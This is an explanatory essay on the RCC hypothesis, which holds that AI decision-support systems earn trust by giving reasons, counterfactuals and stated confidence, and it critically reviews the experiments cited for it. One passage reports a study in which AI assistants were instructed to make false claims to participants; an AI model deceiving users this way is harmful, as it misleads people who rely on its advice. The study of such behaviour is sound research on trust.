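# Reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence as sources of trust in a decision partner

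## What does the hypothesis claim?

An AI decision support system is a program that recommends a decision and leaves a person to make it. Social workers use such systems to assess reports of child abuse, and lenders use them to assess loan applications. The benefit of a recommendation depends partly on the person, who may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make a system's outputs understandable to people, have therefore looked for kinds of explanation that would help people avoid both mistakes.

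In 2024 the philosopher John Dorsch and his co-author Maximilian Moll proposed the RCC hypothesis, named after reasons, counterfactuals and confidence. They proposed that a system should give its user the reasons for a recommendation, explain how the recommendation would change if the facts were different, and state how confident it is. People would then find the system trustworthy, they argued, because these same things make a human partner seem trustworthy. Dorsch and Moll reviewed other people's studies and offered a theory to explain them, but ran no experiment of their own. Dorsch lists the paper as forthcoming in a Springer volume on the philosophy of AI in his list of publications, *John's Research*.

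### Two hikers at a crossroads

The case for the hypothesis starts from a thought experiment. Two people hiking through difficult mountain country come to a crossroads and disagree about which path to take. One, the local, has long experience of the terrain but no technical expertise. The other, the navigator, is an expert with navigation technology but knows nothing about the terrain. What does the local need to hear from the navigator before switching to the navigator's path?

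The local stands for the professional who uses an AI system, and the navigator stands for the system. Dorsch and Moll think the local needs reasons first, and that these must be about the terrain. The local can weigh a reason like "There has been a landslide on the other path" against years of experience, but not one like "The software ranked this path higher."

Next, the local needs to be able to ask what-if questions, such as what the navigator would decide if the river were high or if it started to snow. The answers are counterfactuals, statements of what the decision would have been had some fact been different. Dorsch and Moll describe this part as a dialogue in which the local puts forward counterexamples and watches whether and how the navigator's prediction changes. A navigator who recites one prepared what-if has not shown counterfactual responsiveness, which is the ability to answer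 further what-ifs and to back down when the local raises a fact that ought to change the decision.

Finally, the local needs to know how confident the navigator is, and preferably how that confidence would change with the facts. Dorsch and Moll give the example of someone who is 90% confident but would be only 40% confident if things were different.

They combine reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence in a template sentence for AI systems. The system recommends an action, states its confidence as a percentage and names the fact that supports the choice. It then gives the lower confidence it would have if that fact did not hold, the action it would recommend instead, and its confidence in that action. The navigator might say: "Take the north path. I'm 85% confident, because the footbridge is open. If it were closed, I'd be only 15% confident in the north path and I'd recommend the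 ridge, at 70%." (The last two figures leave a 15% chance that neither path goes through.) A local who knows that the bridge washes out every May can then check whether it is open, and knows how the recommendation changes if it is closed.

*John Dorsch* (2025) is Peleška and Krutský's account of a talk that Dorsch gave to their discussion group. One of his real cases is a social worker who has to judge possible child abuse with the help of a numerical score. Dorsch thinks the system should also tell the social worker which input mattered most and what would have changed the recommendation, because the score alone is not enough.

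### The argument

Dorsch and Moll argue from two premises. The first is that AI decision support systems are "epistemic quasi-partners", where "epistemic" means to do with knowledge and belief. These systems bring something expert and distinctive to a decision but lack the social responsibility of a genuine partner. The second premise is that people perceive epistemic partners, genuine or quasi, as epistemically trustworthy if those partners engage in sound epistemic practices when they explain their decisions. Dorsch and Moll conclude that people will perceive AI systems as epistemically trustworthy if designers build the systems to engage in these practices.

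Sound epistemic practices are, roughly, the habits by which people who reason well together work out what to believe. Dorsch and Moll illustrate the idea with examples rather than a strict definition. The examples are giving and getting reasons, offering counterexamples and responding to them, and asking how confident someone is and saying how confident you are. The three parts of the hypothesis are these habits applied to a machine, and Dorsch and Moll leave room for others. They also accept a fairly wide range of things as reasons. A doctor compares a patient with known cases and a lawyer cites precedent, so a system that shows its user a similar past case is giving a reason too.

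The hypothesis depends mostly on its premise about how people perceive their partners. Experiments can test this premise because it is a claim about what people respond to. It covers human partners as well as machines, so studies of how people take advice from one another are as relevant as studies of AI.

The premise is weaker than the hiking story. In the story, the local cannot switch without the three things. The premise is only that an adviser who does these things will seem trustworthy, so people might also trust an adviser on other grounds, such as a long record of being right. It seems fairer to hold the authors to the weaker claim, since they point out that people routinely trust machines without understanding their inner workings. The authors also treat each of the three as a separate hypothesis about what causes perceived trust, so one could be false while the other two are true.

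An AI system is only a *quasi*-partner because nobody can hold it responsible in the way that the local can hold the navigator responsible for carelessly leading both hikers into a ravine. Dorsch and Moll accept that the system is really a tool, and they treat its partnership as a useful fiction that helps designers decide how the tool should explain itself.

The fiction also separates Dorsch and Moll's view from a rival theory, on which people trust machines that resemble humans. A designer who followed that theory might give the system a face and a friendly voice, and so win trust by exploiting people's bias towards their own kind. Dorsch and Moll want designers to borrow only the human habit of giving reasons, and their template for the machine even avoids the word "I". Their argument does not settle whether users keep the fiction in mind when a system argues with them in fluent sentences,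 which is an empirical question.

### Seeming trustworthy, being trustworthy and being followed

The hypothesis is about perceived trust (how trustworthy people think an adviser is), not trustworthiness (whether the adviser deserves their trust). For example, a navigator with an out-of-date map could give clear reasons, answer every what-if question and state 90% confidence, but still be wrong at half the crossroads.

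Dorsch and Moll assume that the machine cannot lie or intentionally mislead, which sets part of this problem aside. The assumption suits a simple statistical model better than a chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the assistants made false claims because the researchers told them to, and could have answered correctly without those instructions. Even participants who had learned when to rely on an assistant were unsure whether its false claims came from malicious instructions or honest mistakes.

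The trust at issue is also epistemic trust, which is trust in someone as a source of true or well-founded beliefs. The local might trust the navigator in this way, accepting everything the navigator reports about the map, and still doubt that the navigator would stay behind if the local twisted an ankle. Philosophers tend to agree that moral trust requires something beyond reliability, but they disagree about what. Goodwill is one candidate, and Dorsch does not think that machines have it. Peleška and Krutský report Dorsch's view that an AI system can be epistemically trustworthy, meaning that its information is reliable, without being a moral agent. Dorsch also lists a forthcoming paper with Moll and Deroy that argues for AI that is epistemically, not morally, trustworthy. Some philosophers would not apply the word "trust" to machines at all.

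Trust, an attitude, also differs from reliance, which means acting on an adviser's recommendation, whatever one says about trusting it. People can rely on an adviser they distrust, for example when they have no better option. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) draws on interviews with students who doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but used it anyway. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

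This matters when reading experiments, because researchers usually measure trust by asking for ratings and reliance by watching behaviour. The two often agree. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants' ratings of their advisers mostly matched how far they relied on them. But participants in one experiment still followed an unhelpful assistant's advice on 61% of the final trials, even though they had recognised the evidence against it and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

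A single trust rating can hide several opinions. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compared financial advice in the style of an AI system with advice in the style of an online community. Participants judged the community-style advice safer and better as a message, but thought its source less knowledgeable. These differences largely cancelled out, and trust in the two did not differ significantly. An explanation could likewise change what people think of an adviser without changing the overall trust score.

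### The problem of algorithm aversion

Dorsch and Moll suggest that their approach could reduce algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, illustrate this tendency with a drive to work. Someone who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives twenty minutes late will probably not dwell on the mistake. If the GPS had suggested the detour, the same person might become reluctant to use the GPS again.

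In the main task of their experiments, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done, using data from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the round that counted toward a cash bonus, some participants saw how the model's predictions compared with the true results, some saw how a human's compared, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the bonus would depend on the model's predictions or a human's. In most of the studies the human was the participant, and in one it was somebody else.

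The model forecast more accurately than the humans in all five studies. On the MBA task the human forecasters made 15 to 29% more error, and on a second task, ranking American states by airline passengers, they made 90 to 97% more. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters at work, 610 (83%) saw the model outperform the human, and this group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Seeing the human make mistakes, often larger than the model's, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

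These participants saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, with no reasons, what-if answers or confidence levels for individual forecasts. The studies therefore establish the problem but do not test Dorsch and Moll's remedy. The remedy might help, because a wrong forecast looks less like a malfunction if it came with a stated confidence of 55%. But if people abandon a model because they have watched it err, a good reason for its next forecast may not persuade them to use it again.

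The problem also looks smaller than it did in 2015. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 136 studies, with more than 119,000 participants, that compared people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human in the same role. People accepted AI less, but the average gap was small, at 0.15 of a standard deviation, and acceptance of AI has risen over time. The gaps for attitudes (0.12) and behaviour (0.17) did not differ significantly, but behavioural acceptance was clearly lower than attitudinal acceptance once the analysis controlled for other features of the studies.

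The results behind the average range from strong rejection of AI to strong preference for it. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than humans and the task does not seem to call for personal treatment, as with fraud detection but not therapy. An explanation that raised trust everywhere would therefore help where people resist good algorithmic advice, but could do harm where they already lean towards the machine.

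### Limits on where it applies

Dorsch and Moll limit the hypothesis to systems whose predictions can be explained in human terms and that can be given reliable confidence scores. The first condition alone excludes some systems, because a prediction may rest on many weak statistical associations that correspond to nothing a hiker or a social worker would recognise as a reason.

The confidence condition is harder to meet than it looks in the template. Dorsch and Moll allow the percentage to be the system's accuracy, its precision (how often it is right when it flags a case) or its recall (the share of true cases it catches), all of which describe its record over many cases. If the navigator's software is right 85% of the time overall, that figure is the same whether the footbridge is open or closed. The second half of the template needs an estimate for the case at hand, and Peleška and Krutský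 object that a specific figure for each prediction is often not feasible. Many models output a probability for each case, but this is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given at 80% are right.

A useful counterfactual concerns a situation close to the actual one, such as one more phone call to a child welfare service, but Dorsch acknowledges that it is not obvious what counts as close. A closed footbridge surely does, but a dry summer instead of a wet one is less clear, and the system's designers would have to decide. Peleška and Krutský would also add the condition that explanations should reflect the model's actual reasoning. The two premises don't require this, since a false but plausible reason might raise perceived trust just as well.

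### Three readings of the claim

The hypothesis can mean at least three things, and the paper gives some support to each. One is that reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence raise *ratings* of trustworthiness, which the argument's conclusion suggests because it is about how people perceive AI systems. Another is that they raise *reliance*, which the hiking story suggests because it is about changing one's mind. Experimenters can test for reliance with the switch percentage, which is how often people who disagree with an adviser adopt its answer.

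The most ambitious reading is that reasons, counterfactuals and stated confidence improve *appropriate reliance*, meaning that people follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Dorsch and Moll start from the principle that a good explanation helps people trust a system as much as it deserves. They narrow this to perceived trustworthiness to keep the argument short, but end by claiming the larger benefit for accurate systems.

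An invented example shows how reliance and accuracy can change separately. Suppose the hikers disagree at ten crossroads with two paths each, and the navigator is right at six. Without explanations, the local switches to the navigator's path five times, three times when the navigator is right and twice when the navigator is wrong, so the pair takes the right path five times. Suppose that with explanations, the local switches seven times, four times when the navigator is right and three times when the navigator is wrong. Reliance has gone up, but the pair still takes the right path only five times. With a different explanation, the local might switch five times, but only when the navigator is right. Reliance is then the same as it was without explanations, but the pair takes the right path nine times.

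*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experimental evidence that explanations can lead to the bad outcome in this example, increasing reliance without improving the joint performance of person and machine. High trust ratings don't rule out this outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may place high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without having properly assessed its advice.

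Dorsch and Moll's restriction to accurate systems is important here. If the navigator were right in nine disagreements out of ten, almost anything that made the local switch more often would lead to better paths, and raising reliance would be nearly the same as making it appropriate. The closer the two hikers are in skill, the more it matters *which* recommendations the explanation persuades the local to accept.

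Moll and Dorsch's later work suggests that this reading also has the least evidence behind it. In *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (2025), they extended the approach from systems that learn from labelled examples to systems that learn by trial and reward. They reviewed the literature from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured whether explanations improved people's decisions.

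## How strong is the evidence it was built on?

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers ran experiments in which people made predictions with help from a small statistical model. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, reviewed eight of these studies and argued that their theory explains the results. The original studies support the theory less than the review suggests. In several places, the review reports measurements the researchers did not take or comparisons they did not make.

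All eight studies used some form of the income prediction task, sometimes alongside other tasks. Participants read a short profile of a real person from an old American census, listing details such as age, education, occupation and marital status, and guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model trained on the same census also makes a prediction. The task is quick, anyone can attempt it, and the researchers know the right answer. Dorsch and Moll chose studies that shared a task so that differences between tasks would not distort the comparison. A drawback is that most of the participants were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the subject, unlike the social worker or the local hiker.

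### Showing how confident the model is

The evidence on confidence comes mainly from *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020). The researchers recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 profiles. For each profile, participants made a guess, saw some information about the model, and then chose between their own guess and the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

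Zhang and colleagues varied whether participants saw the model's confidence, whether they saw its prediction, and whether the model had access to marital status, the most informative fact in the profile. This made eight combinations, with nine people in each.

The main measure was the switch percentage, which counts only cases where the participant disagreed with the model, because a participant who agreed may have ignored it. Participants who could not see the prediction could not disagree with it, so for them the measure was the share of all profiles on which they let the model decide. The main result pools these two rather different kinds of behaviour.

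People switched more often when they saw the model's confidence (F(1,64)=4.64, p=.035). A gap at least this large would turn up about 3.5% of the time if showing confidence made no difference, so this result is fairly weak evidence on its own. The pattern across confidence levels is much clearer (F(4,256)=15.8, p<.001). Showing the score raised switching mainly when the model's confidence was above 80%. Below 60%, people who saw the score seemed to switch slightly less than people who did not. Without the score, people switched at about the same rate however confident the model was.

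Participants used the score sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same profiles were hard for both. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few mistakes for it to correct. People who kept their own answer when its confidence was low did no better than the model. Dorsch and Moll report this result correctly and reasonably conclude that a system helps most when it draws on different knowledge than its user does.

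Their explanation of why confidence worked is less well supported. They attribute part of its effect to "propositional format", meaning that the model's confidence came as a declarative sentence, much like a reason a person might give. Their example is "The model is 90% confident that this person earns over $50,000." Participants instead read that the model's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" for similar individuals, with a number in place of N. Zhang and colleagues compared this wording with no confidence information, but not with a bare percentage, a dial or any other format, so their experiment cannot show that sentence form matters. The wording also describes a success rate on similar cases, so people may have responded to an apparently good track record rather than to anything resembling a reason.

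### The nine people who saw a chart

Zhang and colleagues' second experiment tested feature charts, which have one bar for each fact in the profile. In their version, an orange bar meant that the fact pushed the model towards predicting a high income, a blue bar meant the opposite, and a longer bar meant a stronger push. Another bar showed the starting point, which was that an average person in the data was unlikely to earn more than $50,000.

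SHAP and LIME are two common ways to calculate such bars. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each fact's bar shows the average difference the fact makes when added to different sets of the other facts. LIME makes many small changes to one profile, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the bars.

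Zhang and colleagues compared nine people who saw the charts with nine from the first experiment who had seen the model's confidence and nine who had seen only its prediction. The chart group switched less often than the confidence group (p<.001) and about as often as the prediction-only group (p=.66). The three groups did not differ significantly on a looser measure, how often people's final answers matched the model's.

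Dorsch and Moll conclude that feature charts are "epistemically opaque", meaning that ordinary users cannot turn them into reasons for believing the prediction. They point out that a reader could work out the model's confidence by adding up the bars, since a total near zero means low confidence, but that few people would think to do this. That seems plausible, but a group of nine is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the fact that people did not switch does not show what they failed to understand.

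### Explaining the confidence score

For counterfactuals, Dorsch and Moll rely on *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* by Le, Miller and colleagues (2022). They incorrectly report in their review that this experiment also used the switch percentage and that counterfactuals raised both switching and accuracy. Le and colleagues did not measure switching or the accuracy of people's own decisions. Participants never predicted anyone's income, so they had no answer to switch from.

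Each participant answered ten questions about the model. Each question described three people for whom the model had made the same prediction, and asked which prediction the model was most confident about. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored 0. Afterwards, participants rated how much they trusted the model, on a scale that covered qualities such as reliability, predictability and safety. Le and colleagues ran the experiment once with predictions of income and once with predictions of whether an employee would leave a company. Each version had 90 participants, in three groups of 30.

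One group saw only the profiles and the model's predictions. The other two groups also saw how the model's confidence would change if some fact were different, either in a table or in a graph. A search procedure found small changes to the profile that would push the confidence past a chosen level. With either format, people who saw counterfactuals answered more questions correctly and rated the model as more trustworthy. This supports the hypothesis if it is read as saying that counterfactuals raise *ratings*.

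The counterfactuals came with confidence scores, and the comparison group saw neither, so the scores alone might have raised trust. A third group that saw the confidence score for the original profile but no counterfactuals would have separated the two effects.

The missing scores also put the comparison group at a disadvantage on the quiz. In the paper's main example, the model predicts with 91.5% confidence that a 34-year-old service worker who is divorced or widowed earns less than $50,000. If the worker had never married, the confidence would be 94.4%, and if the worker were married, it would be 43.6%. The sample question describes three 25-year-olds who differ only in marital status. Anyone who has seen the three scores can pick the person who never married, while someone in the comparison group has to guess how marital status affects the model's prediction.

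Le, Miller and colleagues later analysed participants' written reasons in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023). Most of the correct answers about categories such as marital status or occupation came from people who read them off the examples without mentioning a general pattern. Some participants would not extend a pattern. One had seen that the model's confidence varied with pay for sales representatives, but doubted that the same held for laboratory technicians. Such caution is reasonable in someone who doesn't know how the model works, but it suggests that the counterfactuals taught people more about particular cases than about the model.

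Dorsch and Moll also conclude from this experiment that designers should present counterfactuals as graphs where possible. But graphs produced more trust than tables only in the income version, and they did not significantly improve people's answers in either version. The review reverses the marital status example. In the original, the model becomes less confident when a divorced person becomes married, but Dorsch and Moll describe it becoming less confident when a married person becomes divorced.

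### What does "91.5% confident" mean?

The 91.5% in this example is not the probability that the prediction is right. Le and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two possible outcomes. If the model gives one outcome a probability of P, it gives the other 1 − P, and its confidence is

|P − (1 − P)| = |2P − 1|.

A model that is evenly split has a confidence of 0. The probability of the predicted outcome is (1 + confidence) / 2. For the divorced or widowed worker, this gives (1 + 0.915) / 2 = 0.9575, or about 96%.

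| Marital status | Confidence shown | Probability that income is below $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never married | 94.4% | 97% |
| Divorced or widowed | 91.5% | 96% |
| Married | 43.6% | 72% |

A participant who reads "43.6%" might think the prediction is probably wrong, although the model assigns it a 72% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues used the probability itself, so their scores ran from 50% to 100%. A score of 80% in their experiment corresponds to 60% in this one.

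The difference matters for Dorsch and Moll's example of an adviser who is 90% confident but would be only 40% confident if things were different. Suppose there are two options. If the figures are probabilities, the adviser would favour the other option in the changed situation. If they are gaps, the adviser would still give the original option a 70% chance and keep recommending it. A designer who followed the template would need to tell users which kind of figure they were reading.

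Le and colleagues' search allowed only changes that left the model's prediction the same. Their participants therefore learned what would lower the model's confidence but not what would change its prediction, although Dorsch and Moll's template requires both.

### If-then rules, charts and similar cases

The evidence on reasons starts with *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which proposed explaining a model's predictions with if-then rules. Each rule contains a few facts that nearly guarantee the prediction, whatever the other facts are. For a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a rule might be that if a review contains the word "bittersweet", the model classifies it as positive.

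Dorsch and Moll report that these rules beat LIME feature charts at improving participants' accuracy. A few paragraphs later, they describe the same experiment as a test of how well people could predict the model's behaviour, which is a different skill. Someone might correctly predict that a model will reject a loan application without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also treat the experiment as a test of predicting the model, and they found weaknesses in its design. Participants did not have to answer every question, which favours rules that cover few cases. They could also do well by guessing the correct answer, since the model was usually right. The experiment also lacked a comparison group that studied the same examples without explanations.

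Hase and Bansal designed a stricter test with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted what a model would do with film reviews or census profiles, first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal made sure that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so that guessing the truth would not help. In *forward simulation*, students studied some explained cases and then predicted the model's output on new ones. In *counterfactual simulation*, they saw a case with its explanation and predicted what the model would do if the case were altered. Researchers still use both versions, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) lists recent work that extends them to the explanations language models write for their own answers.

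The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- a feature chart made with LIME
- an if-then rule
- a prototype, meaning the most similar known case, with a score for how similar it was
- the smallest set of edits that would flip the model's prediction
- a combination of the other four

Hase and Bansal reported 20 comparisons, of which only two were statistically significant. Feature charts improved students' predictions on census profiles by about 11 percentage points (p=.014), and prototypes improved their predictions about altered cases by about 10 points (p=.032). About one comparison in 20 would pass the usual threshold by luck alone, and Hase and Bansal urged caution because their margins of error were wide. On census profiles, the plausible improvement was about 2 to 20 points for charts and about −4 to 14 for if-then rules. These ranges overlap too much to conclude that charts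 are better than rules, although Dorsch and Moll describe charts as outperforming the alternatives.

The success of charts counts against a theory that calls them opaque. Dorsch and Moll reply that these students could read charts because they had technical training. They also think if-then rules did badly here because Hase and Bansal displayed them without clear "if" and "then" labels, which is the only difference they can identify. But Hase and Bansal themselves listed others: the balanced cases, the compulsory answers and the comparison with unexplained examples. Any of these might explain why their result conflicts with the earlier one.

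Dorsch and Moll have better support for their explanation of why if-then rules are a poor guide to altered cases. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, the rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a review positive. The altered review had "teary" in its place, along with two other changes, and the model judged it negative. The rule does not cover reviews without "bittersweet", so it did not help students.

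The review omits a result from Hase and Bansal that bears directly on counterfactuals. They tested a form of counterfactual explanation, the smallest set of edits that would flip a prediction, which is closer to Dorsch and Moll's template than anything in Le and colleagues' experiment. The explanations did not reliably help students predict the model's output, even on altered cases, where the gain was about 2 points (p=.667). This counts against the idea that people find counterfactuals easy to reason with, but it doesn't show that such explanations fail to raise trust, which Hase and Bansal did not measure.

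The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its prediction. These ratings did not predict whether they then answered correctly. The combined explanation was among the best rated, but it brought no clear improvement. If this holds more widely, people can't reliably tell whether an explanation has helped them.

### Do the explanations lead people to follow bad advice?

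Dorsch and Moll acknowledge that an explanation could work too well and cause over-reliance. They discuss several studies relevant to this risk, but some of their reassurance depends on misreading those studies.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked 102 machine learning students to check cases that a model had flagged as high incomes. The students judged ten cases without a feature chart and then again with one. They were right 59% of the time without charts and 61% with them, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than 5 percentage points. These students also had technical training, so training alone does not make charts useful, at least for judging whether a prediction is correct.

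Weerts and colleagues showed students the model's confidence in both conditions, so they did not compare confidence with charts. In a footnote, Dorsch and Moll take the study to show that confidence did no better than charts, and they blame poorly calibrated scores.

The review also reports that people took an unintuitive chart as a sign that the model should be less confident. Weerts and colleagues wrote only that students "adjusted" the score, and in the one example they quote, the adjustment was upward. One group noticed that the model's confidence was low mainly because the person had made a capital gain. They thought this was a strange reason to expect a low income, so they judged the true probability to be higher. The students were correcting the model with their own knowledge, much as the local might correct the navigator. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 22 group reports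 that the students wrote afterwards, but it fits Dorsch and Moll's picture of a partnership better than their summary of it does.

Dorsch and Moll write that displaying a model's confidence caused anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, in people who knew little about the subject. The next study, *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* by Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), found anchoring, but from feature charts. Its 36 participants taught a model by labelling cases, twelve unaided, twelve with the model's predictions, and twelve with both predictions and charts. Compared with predictions alone, adding charts helped people who were good at the task but harmed those who were bad at it, who more often agreed with the model when it was wrong.

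This result is fragile, with twelve people per group and a p value of .05. If it holds, the warning applies to explanations that try to give reasons, not to stated confidence. The charts also had a benefit that the review leaves out. People who saw them trusted an early, barely trained version of the model less than the other groups did, and they trusted a later, better version more than the early one (2.99 out of 5, against 2.42). The charts cannot have been wholly opaque if they helped people tell a bad model from a good one.

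Dorsch and Moll's main reassurance is that people over-rely on stated confidence only when it appears without reasons. They cite *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023), which analysed data from 289 people doing the income task. Participants who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 72.1% for people with no help. Seeing confidence made them agree with the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

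Ma and colleagues compared this with three arrangements that considered the person's ability as well as the model's. They used each participant's earlier answers to estimate their chance of getting a given case right. In the first arrangement, participants saw this estimate beside the model's. In the second, they answered before seeing the recommendation whenever they were more likely than the model to be right. In the third, they always saw a feature explanation, but did not see the recommendation in those same cases. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 77%, and people followed wrong advice less often.

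None of these arrangements paired the model's confidence with its reasons, so the study doesn't support the idea that reasons make confidence safer. The arrangement with explanations reduced over-reliance, but it often withheld the advice altogether, which would itself reduce over-reliance. Ma and colleagues do show that people benefit from knowing when their own judgement is better than the model's. The hypothesis doesn't cover this, because all three of its parts concern what the adviser discloses about itself.

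Dorsch and Moll stay closer to their source when they describe *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). In this study, feature-based explanations increased over-reliance without improving decisions. Explanations that showed similar cases led to better decisions than feature-based ones, and helped people and the model do better together than either did alone. This is the best evidence in the review that a particular kind of reason improves decisions. Dorsch and Moll think examples work by drawing people away from quick intuition and into deliberate reasoning. Chen and colleagues see intuition more positively. They trace the results to people's intuitions about the likely outcome, the features and the limits of AI, and they want explanations that help people use these intuitions well.

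### What can a theory fitted afterwards claim?

Dorsch and Moll knew all these results before they proposed their theory. That is a normal way to arrive at a theory, and they call their defence an initial one. But agreement with results that a theory was designed to fit is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction, especially when the theory is flexible. Dorsch and Moll attribute the failures of charts to opacity and their successes to the participants' training. They attribute the successes of if-then rules to their match with ordinary reasoning and their failures to the display. Each explanation might be true, but together they would have accommodated almost any pattern of results.

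The theory also explains some effects that the studies do not show, namely that confidence works better as a sentence, that counterfactuals make people switch, and that reasons prevent over-reliance on confidence. This weakens Dorsch and Moll's case against rival theories, on which people trust a machine when they understand how it works or know when it makes mistakes. They object that these theories cannot explain why confidence, counterfactuals and prototypes raise perceived trust so effectively, but the evidence for that effectiveness is patchier than they assume. Hase and Bansal's experiment provides none for prototypes, because it tested whether people could predict what the model would do, not whether they trusted it.

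The evidence gives no support to Dorsch and Moll's theory over the rival theory that people trust machines that resemble humans. They accept that the rival theory explains the same results, and they object to it on ethical grounds. Their objection may be a good reason not to build humanlike machines, but it doesn't show that the theory is false. To separate the two theories, an experimenter would have to vary how human an adviser seems while keeping its reasons the same.

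The studies also differ from the example of the two hikers. Participants could not ask the model a question or offer it a counterexample, and they had no human partner to compare it with. The studies therefore left the argument's main premise, about how people perceive partners who reason well, largely untested. In one experiment, people were more willing to adopt a model's answer when they saw that its confidence was high. In another, people who saw confidence scores together with counterfactuals gave a model higher trust ratings. The results on reasons conflict, and most of them concern bar charts that Dorsch and Moll would not count as good reasons.

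Their explanations suggest three predictions that could fail, so a success would be informative. If sentence form matters, people should switch more often after reading "nine times out of ten" than after seeing a bar nine-tenths full. If labels make if-then rules useful, adding labels to Hase and Bansal's display should improve students' predictions. And if reasons make stated confidence safer, people who see both should follow wrong advice less often than people who see confidence alone.

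## Do people trust an adviser more when it gives reasons?

Experiments on how people take advice from one another offer one test of Dorsch and Moll's main premise. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far the participant moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

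Suppose someone guesses that life expectancy in Brazil is 60, sees another person's guess of 80, and settles on 65. They moved 5 years out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 5/20 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual weight between 0.2 and 0.3. People therefore count their own opinion roughly three times as heavily as someone else's.

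### Why do people discount advice?

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, suggested that people give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own because they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. This explanation fits Dorsch and Moll's work well. If it is right, advisers should have more influence when they state their reasons. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

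Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested the explanation by misleading people about which answer was their own. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their estimates beside another person's and could change their answer. On one question, the participant's real estimate was labelled as the other person's, and a number chosen by the researchers was labelled as the participant's. Only 23 people said afterwards that they had noticed.

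Hidden reasons can't be the whole explanation for why people discount advice. If they were, the other 76 should have favoured the supposed advice, since the reasons for it were their own. Instead, they leaned towards the number they believed was theirs, and the same thing happened in three further experiments.

The researchers suggest that people are wary of others' opinions by default, because others' interests rarely match their own exactly. They say that trust in an honest and competent adviser can overcome this wariness, and so can a strong argument. On this view, an argument can work as an alternative to trust. A stranger who shows you that you are holding the map upside down will change your mind, even if you still think the stranger is a fool. For Dorsch and Moll's claim to hold, the stranger must also come to seem trustworthy.

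### Arguments that people can check

Arguments can change minds without help from the adviser's reputation. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave 42 students in Paris three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, each student read an argument that an earlier participant had given.

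Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%). Nobody switched in the 35 cases where a student had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one. The arguments came from someone with no special authority and contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", so neither expertise nor confidence can account for the difference.

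A larger experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, looks at Linda, and Linda looks at Patrick, who is unmarried. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people think it is impossible to tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched after reading a correct argument, and 62 of those could then explain the solution. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle gave up their answer.

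The researchers also reworded the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked. Only one of 26 people accepted the argument, which suggests that people were following the logic and not just the wording.

In Switzerland, 98 students tried the puzzle first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the groups analysed, at least one member had already solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 groups adopted the correct answer. In four of those groups, the most confident member had got it wrong.

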